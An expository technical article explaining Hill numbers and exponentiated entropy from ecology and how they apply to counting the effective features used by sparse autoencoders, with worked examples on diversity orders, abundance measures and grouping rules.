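# Hill numbers and exponentiated entropy as counts of the features a sparse autoencoder uses

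## Effective numbers in ecology and latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that these entries will be easier to interpret than the original neurons. Hill numbers come from ecology, where they turn a list of relative abundances (40% oak, 25% beech and so on) into one figure, the effective number of species. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) applied one Hill number, the exponential of Shannon entropy, to the entries of an SAE's dictionary and called the result the number of effective features. They interpreted this number as the minimum number of neurons the studied network would need to carry those features without interference.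 The arithmetic is decades old, but this interpretation is recent, and whether it holds depends on details of both the ecological measure and the autoencoder.

### Why entropy is not a count

The simplest measure of biodiversity is species richness, the number of species present. It can mislead badly. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, and so, as Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, points out, it is arguably more accurate to speak of effectively one species. Ecologists therefore also use indices that take abundance into account, and Shannon entropy is among the most popular. If pᵢ is the fraction of individuals that belong to species i, the entropy is

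H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with the sum running over all species present. H measures how uncertain one is about the species of an individual drawn at random. It is zero when there is only one species, and it rises as the individuals spread more evenly over more species. With logarithms to base 2, it is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the individual's species.

In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), which shares its title with Leinster's later book, Jost objected to calling entropy a diversity. Almost any biologist would say that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight. But the larger community's entropy is ln 16 ≈ 2.77, compared with ln 8 ≈ 2.08, an increase of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 (or, in bits, from 3 to 4). Entropy rises whenever diversity does, but the two are not proportional. Jost compared entropy to the radius of a sphere,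 which is a good index of the sphere's volume but is dangerous to substitute for volume in an engineering equation.

The remedy is to convert each index value into the number of equally common species that would produce it. If m species are equally common, each has share 1/m and the Shannon entropy is ln m. Setting ln m equal to the observed entropy H gives m = e^H, which is 8 and 16 for the two communities above. Simpson's index, Σ pᵢ², is the probability that two individuals drawn at random with replacement belong to the same species. For m equally common species that probability is 1/m, so the effective number is 1/Σ pᵢ². Species richness is already a count, so it needs no conversion. *Diversity and Evenness* (Hill, 1973) put these three measures into one notation, in which they differ only in the value of a parameter called the order.

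Leinster describes an uneven community of two equally abundant genera, one containing 45 equally common species and the other only 5. Half of the individuals then belong to species with a share of 1/90, and half to species with a share of 1/10. The entropy is ½ ln 90 + ½ ln 10 = ln 30, and exponentiating it gives this community of 50 species an effective number of 30. This is the number of species in an imaginary, perfectly even community with the same entropy. One could not list 30 particular species that it counts, and in most real cases the effective number is not a whole number.

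Conversion also makes different indices comparable. Jost gives the example of a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index (one minus Simpson's index) of 0.967. These values are on different scales, but as effective numbers they become 100, 50 and 30 species. All three would be 100 in a perfectly even community, and they differ here because a few species dominate. Changes over time are also easier to judge in effective numbers. If entropy falls from 4.5 to 4.1 after some treatment, the effective number of species falls from 90 to 60, but a researcher who saw only the 9% drop in entropy might dismiss it as minor.

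### The replication principle

The replication principle justifies such comparisons. If k communities are equally large, equally diverse and have no species in common, pooling them gives a community k times as diverse as each one. For the exponential of entropy, this follows because pooling divides every species' share by k, which adds ln k to the entropy H, and e^(H + ln k) = k·e^H. Leinster proves the principle for every Hill number and shows that the communities can differ in their number of species and in how common each species is. For example, the principle applies to an island with four equally common species and an island with ten unequally common ones, provided that the second also has an effective number of four. The communities must be equally large, however. If two equally diverse communities held 90% and 10% of the individuals, pooling them would multiply the exponential of entropy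 by about 1.4 instead of 2.

Raw entropy lacks this property, and Leinster illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Jost. An oil company plans work that will destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 equally sized islands. Each island has an effective number of four species, and no two islands share any species, so the effective number for the whole group will drop from 64 to 32. If both sides in the ensuing lawsuit measure diversity by entropy, they can reach opposite conclusions without any arithmetical mistake. The company's lawyers can argue that 83% of the diversity will survive, because ln 32 / ln 64 = 5/6. The environmentalists' lawyers can argue that the work will destroy 83% of the diversity, because the doomed islands also have an entropy of ln 32.

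The same problem can arise with field data. Jost reanalysed a survey of 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rain forest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. A standard way to express similarity is to divide the average diversity within the layers by the diversity of the pooled forest. This ratio would be 1 if the layers had identical inhabitants, and by the replication principle it should be ½ if they had no species in common. The ratio was 0.95 with raw Gini–Simpson values, which most ecologists would take as a sign of a nearly uniform forest, but 0.59 with effective numbers. Any ratio computed from a diversity measure can mislead in this way, including a ratio of features to neurons. This is a good reason to exponentiate entropy before dividing, as Bereska and colleagues did.

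### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

On a given input, a network layer with N neurons produces a list of N numbers, its activation vector. Interpreting that list one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons still responded to several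 features.

Suppose a network uses superposition to represent five features in a layer with two neurons. The five feature directions can be spaced 72° apart in a plane. When one feature is active at strength 1, the activation vector also has a component of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, although neither neighbouring feature is present. These false readings are called interference. A simple threshold removes them if only one feature is ever present at a time. But if two features are present whose directions lie on either side of a third, the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.62, while the two present features get 0.19 each because they partly cancel. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input. In earlier experiments with toy models, Bricken and colleagues found that superposition can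 arise in ordinary training under that condition.

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its hidden layer has D units, usually many more than N, and each unit is called a latent. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes the activations of all the latents,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

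x′ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ

in which dᵢ is the direction belonging to latent i. The D directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

averaged over a large collection of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the latent activations at a price λ, so that most latents stay at zero on any given input (the penalty also distorts the sizes of those that remain).

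Sparsity makes the problem solvable. There are D unknown activations and only N known numbers, so without a further condition, infinitely many combinations of dictionary entries would rebuild the same vector. Finding the sparsest exact combination is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE's encoder computes an approximation in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the network itself cannot access. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail.

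The TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2024, enforces sparsity without the L1 penalty. For each input, it keeps a fixed number of latents, those with the largest activations, and sets the others to zero. Bereska and colleagues trained their autoencoders with the L1 penalty but expect their measure to work with TopK as well.

Researchers usually describe an SAE's sparsity by its L0, the number of latents active on one input, averaged over many inputs. L0 can be much smaller than the number of latents used across a whole dataset. An autoencoder might activate only 20 latents on every input but thousands over the dataset, because different inputs activate different ones. Some latents are dead, meaning that they never fire on the data examined. Bricken and colleagues found that some latents stopped firing during training, and they periodically reset these to match activation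 vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Other latents are always-on, or dense, meaning that they fire on all or most inputs.

### Latents as species

Hill numbers can be computed for things other than species. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) defines diversity as the effective number of types, of which species are one example. Physicists use the same construction for the states of a system, and economists use it for the firms in a market. Information theorists call the exponential of entropy perplexity. In an SAE, each latent is treated as a species, and its abundance is its activation mass, the sum of its activation magnitudes over all the samples. pᵢ is then the latent's share of the total mass. Bereska and colleagues draw this connection, citing Hill and Jost.

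One weakness of the analogy is that butterfly species exist before a fieldworker surveys them, while latents are produced by training the autoencoder. A different dictionary size, penalty or random starting point can produce a different set of latents from the same network. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that when a wider dictionary splits a broad feature into narrower ones, it is uncertain whether researchers are "discovering or creating features". The study of gut bacteria is a closer parallel. Scientists have isolated and classified only a fraction of the species there, so they group DNA sequences into species-like clusters, using algorithms that Leinster calls sophisticated but somewhat arbitrary. The effective number of these groups depends on the clustering as well as the bacteria, just as the effective number of latents depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

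Abundance also differs, because ecologists usually count individuals, whereas activation is a continuous magnitude with no natural unit. A latent that fires 1,000 times at strength 0.1 has the same total activation as one that fires 10 times at strength 10, so this measure is closer to biomass than to a headcount. Multiplying every latent's activations by the same constant leaves all the shares unchanged, but anything in the training procedure that weakens some latents more than others will alter the measured diversity, even if each latent fires on exactly the same inputs as before.

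An individual butterfly also belongs to only one species, while a single input typically activates many latents. In ecology, entropy is the uncertainty about which species a randomly drawn individual belongs to. For an SAE, the random draw has to be of a unit of activation mass, and entropy is the uncertainty about which latent that unit came from. This entropy does not depend on which latents fire together, so two latents that always fire on the same inputs with equal strength contribute as much to it as two equally strong latents that never fire together.

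The standard Hill numbers ignore how similar the types are. Leinster regards this as a glaring deficiency in ecology, since a forest of ten equally common larch species gets the same score as a forest of ten equally common but very different tree species. The same problem can arise in a sparse autoencoder, because its dictionary can contain latents with almost parallel directions, and the formula counts them as separate types.

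## From latent activations to shares and a single count

Bereska and colleagues start with a layer of N neurons and a trained SAE with D latents. They pass S samples through the network, run the SAE on each activation vector, and record zᵢₛ, the activation of latent i on sample s. In symbols, latent i's share of the activation mass is

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

Exponentiating the Shannon entropy of these shares gives the effective count,

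F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and dividing by the number of neurons gives features per neuron,

ψ = F / N

F is 1 if a single latent has all the mass and D if all D latents have equal mass. S has to be large enough for F to stabilize. Under Bereska and colleagues' interpretation of F, a ψ above 1 means superposition.

Suppose an SAE has eight latents with activation masses of 40, 20, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 0. The masses add up to 100, so each mass is also that latent's percentage share.

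| Number of latents | Mass of each | Share of each | −p ln p for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy is 0.367 + 0.322 + 3 × 0.230 + 2 × 0.150 ≈ 1.679, so F = e^1.679 ≈ 5.36. If the layer has four neurons, ψ is about 1.34. Seven latents fired, but F is less than 7 because they were used unequally. The two latents of mass 5 together add 0.300 to the entropy, nearly as much as the 0.322 from the latent of mass 20, although their combined mass is only half as large.

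Real dictionaries are much larger. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues used an existing SAE with 32,768 latents on activation vectors of length 512. About 21,000 latents fired, and the effective count was 5,600, or roughly 11 per neuron. The paper also gives a peak of 10,000 effective features for the same layer, about 20 per neuron, but does not explain the difference.

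### Choosing a measure of abundance

The formula for pᵢ treats total magnitude as abundance, but one could also add up the number of times each latent fires, or the squares of its activations. Consider again a latent that fires 1,000 times at strength 0.1 and another that fires 10 times at strength 10. Both have a mass of 100, so F is 2. If abundance means the number of firings, the weak but frequent latent has 99% of the total and F drops to 1.06. With squared magnitudes F is also 1.06, but now the strong and rare latent has the 99%. (This is different from Simpson's index, which squares the shares after the summing is done.)

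Bereska and colleagues reject firing frequency because it discards the strength of each activation, and squared magnitude because it gives too much weight to outliers. A latent's peak activation would ignore how often it fires. They also reject using the SAE's weights, since a latent that never fires can still have large weights.

Their main argument for magnitude is that the L1 penalty turns total activation into a limited budget, in which each latent has to earn its allocation by improving the reconstruction. According to a derivation in their appendix, an active latent's optimal magnitude is proportional to its marginal contribution to reconstruction quality. The derivation does not follow from the loss function, as a simple case shows. Suppose latent i's dictionary vector has length 1, hold the other latents fixed, and let r be the component along dᵢ of whatever they leave unreconstructed.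 The part of the loss that depends on zᵢ is

(r − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ

which is smallest at zᵢ = r − λ/2, provided that this is positive. The appendix has r/λ instead. If the latent were then switched off, the loss would rise by exactly zᵢ². So if abundance should reflect how much a latent contributes to the training objective, this calculation favours squared magnitude, the option that Bereska and colleagues reject.

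The L1 penalty is λ times the total activation, so pᵢ is exactly latent i's share of the total penalty over the dataset. Magnitude therefore has a clear meaning for SAEs with an L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, so using magnitude there is a convention.

### The length of the dictionary vectors

Magnitudes also depend on the lengths of the dictionary vectors. Latent i adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. Doubling its encoder weights and offset doubles zᵢ on every input, and halving dᵢ then keeps every reconstruction the same, but the latent's mass has doubled. Rescaling all the latents by the same factor doesn't change F, but rescaling just one can. In the eight-latent example, doubling the largest latent's activations lowers F from 5.36 to 4.06, and halving them raises it to 6.17. Rescaling the seven active latents separately could give any value of F above 1 and up to 7 without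 changing the SAE's output.

Researchers who train SAEs with an L1 penalty also have to deal with this ambiguity, because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the activations and lengthening the dictionary vectors, with no gain in sparsity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes the length of every dictionary vector at 1. *Aligned Training* (2026) leaves the lengths free and multiplies each activation by the length of its dictionary vector when computing the penalty.

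Both remedies carry over to the effective count. If the vectors differ in length, one can define latent i's mass as

‖dᵢ‖ Σₛ |zᵢₛ|

which is the total length of everything the latent adds to the reconstructions. Doubling the activations and halving the vector then cancel out. Alternatively, one can convert an SAE after training, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does, by rescaling each dictionary vector to length 1 and adjusting the encoder to compensate. The two methods give identical shares.

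*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes normalising the dictionary vectors as necessary with an L1 penalty but optional with TopK, although it slightly improved reconstruction and the researchers kept it. A TopK autoencoder can therefore train well with dictionary vectors of different lengths, but shares computed from its raw activations would then be arbitrary. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording the lengths whenever comparing dictionaries.

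In the SAEs that Bereska and colleagues trained themselves, the encoder and decoder share their weights, so each latent's dictionary vector is also its encoder vector. This rules out the trade described above, since doubling the dictionary vector would also double the encoder vector. But the vectors can still differ in length, and they mention no constraint that would prevent this. If two latents have vectors of length 1 and 0.5, the second needs twice the activation to contribute as much. Accurate reconstruction probably limits the problem. For a single feature that varies in strength, encoding and decoding with shared weights multiplies the variation by the squared length of the vector, so only a length of 1 reproduces it correctly. Still, weighting each activation by the length of its vector would take almost no extra computation and would remove the doubt.

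### Pooled and per-input counts

Each latent's mass is a sum over all samples, so F describes how the dictionary is used over a whole dataset. For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues added up the activations at every token position in 20,000 text samples. F can change with the dataset. They also measured adversarially trained image classifiers on ordinary images and on images altered to fool the classifier, and the gap between the two counts ranged from negligible to substantial.

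In a convolutional image network, a layer has a separate vector of channel activations for each position in the image. Bereska and colleagues treat each position as a separate sample and set N to the number of channels, so an edge detector that fires all over an image counts as one heavily used latent rather than hundreds of different ones. A latent's mass also grows in proportion to the area it fires on, so a latent that fires on 900 positions of sky has 90 times the mass of one that fires equally strongly on 10 positions of a bird.

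F also does not measure how many latents are active at once, which matters because superposition works well only when few features are present together.

Ecologists have a similar problem with regions that contain several sites. A region can be diverse because each site has many species or because the sites have different species. Jost separates the two using a standard result from information theory. The entropy of the pooled region equals the average entropy within the sites plus the information the site provides about the species. Exponentiating turns this sum into a product, so the diversity of the region (gamma diversity) is the diversity of a typical site (alpha) multiplied by the effective number of distinct sites (beta).

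The same decomposition works for an SAE if each input is a site. Let wₛ be input s's share of all the activation mass, and let Hₛ be the entropy of the latents' shares on that input alone. Then

F = exp(Σₛ wₛHₛ) × exp(I)

where I is the mutual information between latent and input. If one draws a unit of activation mass at random, I is the average reduction in uncertainty about its latent that comes from learning its input. The weights have to be shares of mass, because only then does averaging the inputs' own shares reproduce pᵢ. The first exponential is a per-input count. The second is an effective number of distinct inputs, which is 1 if all inputs use the latents in the same proportions and S if all inputs have equal mass and no two use the same latent.

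Suppose two inputs have equal mass and each uses two latents equally, with no latent in common. The per-input count is 2, the effective number of distinct inputs is 2, and F is 2 × 2 = 4. If both inputs used all four latents equally, F would still be 4, but the per-input count would be 4 and the effective number of distinct inputs would be 1. Unequal masses can reduce the effective number of distinct inputs. If one input in the first example had 90% of the mass, that number would fall to 1.38 and F to 2.77. Jost notes that the decomposition holds for Shannon entropy whatever the weights, but advises against it for the Gini–Simpson index when the weights are unequal. Inputs to an SAE almost always differ in total activation, so order 1 has a practical advantage.

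Bereska and colleagues report only the pooled count. Their 5,600 effective features in Pythia-70M could come from a per-input count of 40 and 140 distinct inputs, or from a per-input count of 400 and 14 distinct inputs. These would be very different networks, and calculating the per-input count from the same activations would distinguish them.

That calculation has to average the entropies before exponentiating. Suppose two inputs have equal mass, and one uses a single latent while the other uses 100 others equally. The correct per-input count is exp(½ ln 1 + ½ ln 100) = 10. Multiplying by 2, the number of distinct inputs, gives F = 20 for the whole dataset. Averaging 1 and 100 directly would give 50.5, so a typical input would appear to use more latents than the whole dataset does.

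### Why the per-input count differs from L0

The average L0 in that example is 50.5, about five times the per-input count, even though each input uses its latents equally. Part of the difference between the two measures therefore comes from how they average over inputs. L0 is usually an ordinary mean, whereas the per-input count is a geometric mean that gives more weight to inputs with more activation mass.

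The measures can also differ on a single input. In *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the exponential of entropy to the entries of one vector. They were studying how to recover sparse signals from noisy measurements, but their results also apply to a vector of latent activations. They prove that the effective number equals L0 times an evenness factor, which is 1 if all the nonzero entries have the same magnitude and smaller otherwise. If five latents fire at strengths 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, L0 is 5 and the effective number is about 3.4, so the evenness factor is about 0.68.

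L0 and the effective number differ most when a vector has a long tail of tiny entries. If 20 latents share 99% of the activation on an input equally, and another 1,000 share the remaining 1%, L0 is 1,020 but the effective number is about 22. Researchers often count a latent as active only if it exceeds a small threshold, as *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. L0 can then depend heavily on the threshold, while the effective number doesn't require one.

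L0 is even less informative for a TopK autoencoder because users fix it in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) criticises this design because it gives simple and complex inputs the same number of active latents. The per-input effective number can still vary between such inputs. With k = 32, it is 32 if all the active latents are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates. However, rescaling a latent does not change L0, whereas the effective number has all the problems with dictionary lengths described above.

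### Other uses of entropy on latent activations

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also exponentiates an entropy, but of eigenvalues instead of shares. It presents an SAE based on matching pursuit, a procedure that selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. To compare this SAE with others, the researchers collect the activations in a matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per latent, and compute the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ. Entry (i, j) is large if latents i and j tend to fire strongly on the same inputs. They then divide each eigenvalue of ZᵀZ by the sum of the eigenvalues and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values. This exponential is called the effective rank.

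Unlike F, effective rank depends on which latents fire together. Two equally strong latents that always fire together give F = 2 but an effective rank of 1. In the earlier example of two inputs that each use two latents of their own, F is 4 and the effective rank is 2. If no two latents ever fire together, ZᵀZ is diagonal, and its effective rank equals the value F would have if it were computed from squared magnitudes.

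On vision models, the effective rank of the matching-pursuit SAE grew steadily as it used more latents per input, while that of standard SAEs soon levelled off. The researchers interpret the growth as a sign that the matching-pursuit SAE combines latents in more varied ways. The pattern was less clear in a small language model trained on simple stories, where the effective rank of the matching-pursuit SAE rose and then fell.

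The co-activation matrix can have a rank higher than the number of neurons, N, because the ReLU makes the latents nonlinear functions of the neurons. Bereska and colleagues considered eigenvalues too but rejected them, arguing that the rank is at most N and so the eigenvalues could never indicate more features than neurons. This would be true if the latents were linear functions of the neurons. But suppose a single neuron x is either 1 or −1, and an SAE has two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with dictionary entries 1 and −1. This SAE reconstructs both values perfectly, and its co-activation matrix has rank 2 although N is 1. Effective rank can therefore be used alongside F, even for dictionaries with many more latents than neurons.

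Other researchers have calculated entropies for individual latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how widely a latent's firings are spread over different tokens. For latents with no close counterpart in a reference SAE, the median entropy was 7.8 to 8.0 bits, equivalent to between 220 and 260 equally common tokens. This is an effective number of tokens per latent, whereas F is an effective number of latents. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) calculates the mutual information between whether a latent fires and which of two datasets the input came from. This resembles I in the decomposition of F, with two datasets in place of S inputs, but it ignores activation strength and is calculated separately for each latent.

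## How the diversity order changes the count

The effective count F is the Hill number of order 1. For any other order q ≥ 0, the Hill number is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum runs over the latents with a nonzero share. (The subscript distinguishes D_q from D, the size of the dictionary.) At q = 0, every latent that fired adds 1 to the sum, so D₀ is the number of latents used. At q = 2 the formula gives 1/Σ pᵢ², the effective number that corresponds to Simpson's index.

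At q = 1 the exponent 1/(1−q) is undefined, but D_q still has a limit. The logarithm of D_q is ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1−q), and the numerator and denominator both go to 0 as q approaches 1. By L'Hôpital's rule, the limit of this logarithm is the ratio of their derivatives at q = 1, which is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the Shannon entropy H. So D₁ = e^H = F. As q goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum and D_q approaches 1/max pᵢ.

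The order controls how much rare latents affect the count. In the example with eight latents, the largest share is 0.40 and the smallest nonzero share is 0.05, a ratio of 8 to 1. At order 0, latents with these shares contribute equally to the sum. At order 2, they contribute 0.16 and 0.0025, a ratio of 64 to 1.

### The count as the reciprocal of an average share

Tuomisto describes the effective number as the number of equally abundant types that would give the observed mean share. For an SAE, suppose we draw a unit of activation mass at random and record pᵢ, the share of the latent it came from. The probability of drawing latent i is also pᵢ. D_q is 1 divided by the average of the recorded shares, and the order q determines the kind of average. The results for the example are as follows.

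| Order | Kind of average | Average share | D_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmonic mean | 0.143 | 7 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 0.187 | 5.36 |
| 2 | arithmetic mean | 0.235 | 4.26 |
| ∞ | maximum | 0.400 | 2.5 |

The Hill number D_q is the reciprocal of a power mean of the shares, (Σ pᵢ · pᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(q−1)). A power mean never falls as its exponent rises (the harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean), so D_q never rises with q. Means with different exponents are equal only if all the shares are equal. Since D_0 is the number of latents used, D_q at any order above 0 equals that number if the shares are equal and is smaller otherwise.

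*Estimating Mean Rarity*, part of the documentation for the R package MeanRarity, describes the same calculation in terms of rarity, which is 1 divided by a species' share. A Hill number is the average rarity. At order 0 this is the ordinary mean weighted by share, which in the example is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 7. Each latent's share times its rarity is 1, so a latent with a millionth of the mass would add as much to the count as the largest one.

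The order also affects ψ, the number of effective features per neuron. If the layer in the example had four neurons, ψ would be 1.75 at order 0, 1.34 at order 1, 1.06 at order 2 and 0.63 at infinite order. The layer would therefore have more effective features than neurons at the first three orders, but fewer at infinite order.

### Order 2 and higher orders

Researchers in several fields use order 2 under different names. Bereska and colleagues mention that physicists call it the participation ratio and that neuroscientists use participation ratios to measure how many neurons contribute to a population's activity. It can be computed directly from the activation masses as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which in the example is 100²/2,350 ≈ 4.26. *SharedSAE* (2026), which presents a single dictionary for several language models, uses the same formula to measure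 how many models use a given latent. With four models, the result is 4 if all of them select the latent equally often and 1 if only one selects it.

Statisticians use order 2 to estimate how many independent samples a weighted sample is equivalent to. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, give an interpretation that also applies to latents. If you draw pairs of units of activation mass at random, with replacement, until both units in a pair come from the same latent, the expected number of pairs is 1/Σ pᵢ², or 4.26 in the example. The expected number of single draws needed to get the most heavily used latent is 1/max pᵢ, or 2.5.

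Orders above 2 can add only limited information. The square of the largest share is at most Σ pᵢ², which is at most the largest share, so D_∞ lies between the square root of D₂ and D₂ itself. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) states these bounds for a family of measures that extends the Hill numbers to similar items. Orders below 2 have no such bounds. If one latent has half the mass and n others share the rest equally, D₂ stays below 4, but D₁ is 2√n, which grows without limit as n increases.

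### How much the order matters for a long tail

The differences are modest in an example with seven active latents, but they can be enormous in a large dictionary. Consider an SAE with 32,768 latents whose masses are proportional to 1/rank. The table gives its Hill numbers with and without the 16,384 least-used latents.

| Order | All latents | Without the least-used half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
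| 1 | about 1,500 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | about 73 | about 64 |
| ∞ | about 11 | about 10 |

In a layer of 512 neurons, the full dictionary would have 64 features per neuron at order 0, 2.9 at order 1 and 0.14 at order 2.

The second column shows that order 1 is still quite sensitive to the tail. The least-used half of the dictionary has about 6% of the activation mass, but removing it reduces F by a third. Bereska and colleagues say that their measure automatically gives less weight to rare activations. This is true compared with counting every latent that fires, but thousands of weak latents can still make up a large part of F.

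Real dictionaries also seem to have long tails. Bereska and colleagues report that the latents' importance follows a power law in the layer of Pythia-70M where about 21,000 latents fired and F was 5,600. They don't give the exponent, but masses proportional to roughly 1/rank^0.8 would fit both numbers and make D₂ about 480, slightly below the layer's 512 neurons. This figure illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for Pythia, because order 2 depends mostly on the few largest latents, where real data often depart from a power law. Still, a layer with 11 features per neuron at order 1 could plausibly have fewer than one per neuron at order 2.

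### Reversed comparisons and diversity profiles

Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks instead of reading it as an absolute count, since changes to the SAE shift all the counts. Such comparisons still depend on the order, because changing it doesn't scale every count equally and can reverse which network has the higher count.

Suppose dictionary A has one latent with half the activation mass and 100 others that share the rest equally, while dictionary B has 10 equally used latents. B's count is 10 at every order. A's count is 101 at order 0, 20 at order 1, 3.96 at order 2, and 2 at infinite order, and it equals B's at an order of about 1.28. A is therefore twice as diverse as B according to F (order 1) but less than half as diverse according to the participation ratio (order 2). Both results are correct, because A uses many more latents than B but also has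 much more of its activation mass in a single latent.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found a reversal of this kind after repeatedly fine-tuning GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds of ordinary sampling (temperature 1, with no words excluded), the first 13,000 words of output contained 24% fewer distinct words than before, but D₂ had grown by 88% (a rise of 0.91 bits in its logarithm). The model had lost rare words, and the most common ones had become less dominant.

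Srivastava also varied the temperature, which controls how random the training samples are. Diversity fell at every order at low temperatures and rose at every order at high temperatures. The change from loss to gain came at about 0.93 for infinite order, 0.96 for order 2, 1.00 for order 1 and 1.04 for order 0. Between about 0.93 and 1.04, whether diversity rose or fell depended on the order chosen.

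Ecologists deal with this problem by plotting D_q against q, a curve called a diversity profile. B's profile is a horizontal line at 10, and A's falls steeply from 101 towards 2. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster recommends using all the Hill numbers, because a researcher who reports only one may be tempted to choose the one with the most welcome result. The book also includes a proof that the complete profile determines the shares, though not which latent has which share.

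If one profile lies above another at every order, the comparison doesn't depend on the order. There is a simple test that guarantees this. Rank the latents in each dictionary by share and add up the shares of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. If these running totals are never higher in the first dictionary than in the second, the first dictionary's profile is at least as high everywhere. A and B fail the test in both directions, since the top latent has 50% of the mass in A and 10% in B, while the top ten have 54.5% in A and 100% in B. (Profiles can also be ordered without passing the test, so a failure doesn't prove that they cross.)

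Moving mass from a heavily used latent to a less used one, without reversing their ranks, never lowers the count at any order. In the eight-latent example, moving 5 units from the latent with 40 to one with 10 raises the count from 5.36 to 5.66 at order 1, from 4.26 to 4.76 at order 2 and from 2.5 to 2.86 at infinite order. The count at order 0 stays at 7.

If two dictionaries' diversity profiles cross, there is no purely mathematical way to decide which is more diverse. Newman and Peres-Neto describe the same dilemma for a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two communities, one with more species and the other with a more even distribution. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree likewise conclude that researchers have to choose how sensitive their measure should be to rare and common species.

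### The grouping rule at order 1

The best mathematical argument for order 1 concerns what happens when a dictionary has distinct groups of latents. Let group A have a fraction 1−m of the total mass and group B the remaining fraction m, with no latents in common. If latent i has share aᵢ within group A, its share of the whole is (1−m)aᵢ, and its logarithm is ln(1−m) + ln aᵢ. Group B works in the same way. Substituting these shares into the entropy formula and collecting terms gives

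H = h(m) + (1−m)H_A + mH_B

where H_A and H_B are the entropies within the groups and

h(m) = −(1−m) ln(1−m) − m ln m

is the uncertainty about which group a random unit of mass belongs to. Exponentiating both sides gives

F = exp(h(m)) × F_A^(1−m) × F_B^m

The first factor is the effective number of groups, which is 2 if the groups have equal mass and close to 1 if one of them has nearly all of it. The product of the remaining factors is the geometric mean of the groups' counts, weighted by mass. Dictionary A above consists of a single latent and a group of 100, each with half the mass, so F = 2 × 1^½ × 100^½ = 20. If two groups have equal mass and equal counts, F is twice the count of either one, as the replication principle requires.

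The rule can also give an upper limit on F when only summary figures are available. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a TopK autoencoder with about 128 active latents per input had approximately 86% of its activation mass in the top 10% of its latents. For a given division of mass between these latents and the rest, F is highest if the latents within each group are equally used. In a dictionary of D latents, F can therefore be at most

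exp(h(0.14)) × (0.1D)^0.86 × (0.9D)^0.14 ≈ 0.20D

So even if every latent in this autoencoder fired, the effective count could be no more than a fifth of the dictionary's size.

Other orders have grouping rules too, but they are less convenient. The sum Σ pᵢ^q splits into one part for each group, which gives

D_q^(1−q) = (1−m)^q × (D_q of A)^(1−q) + m^q × (D_q of B)^(1−q)

At order 0, the groups' counts add up. At order 2, 1/D₂ is (1−m)² divided by A's count plus m² divided by B's. For the TopK autoencoder, this limits D₂ to about 13% of the dictionary. In each case the groups' counts and masses determine the total. But the weights (1−m)^q and m^q add up to 1 for every m only at order 1, so that is the only order at which the groups contribute to the average in proportion to their mass, with a separate factor for the effective number of groups.

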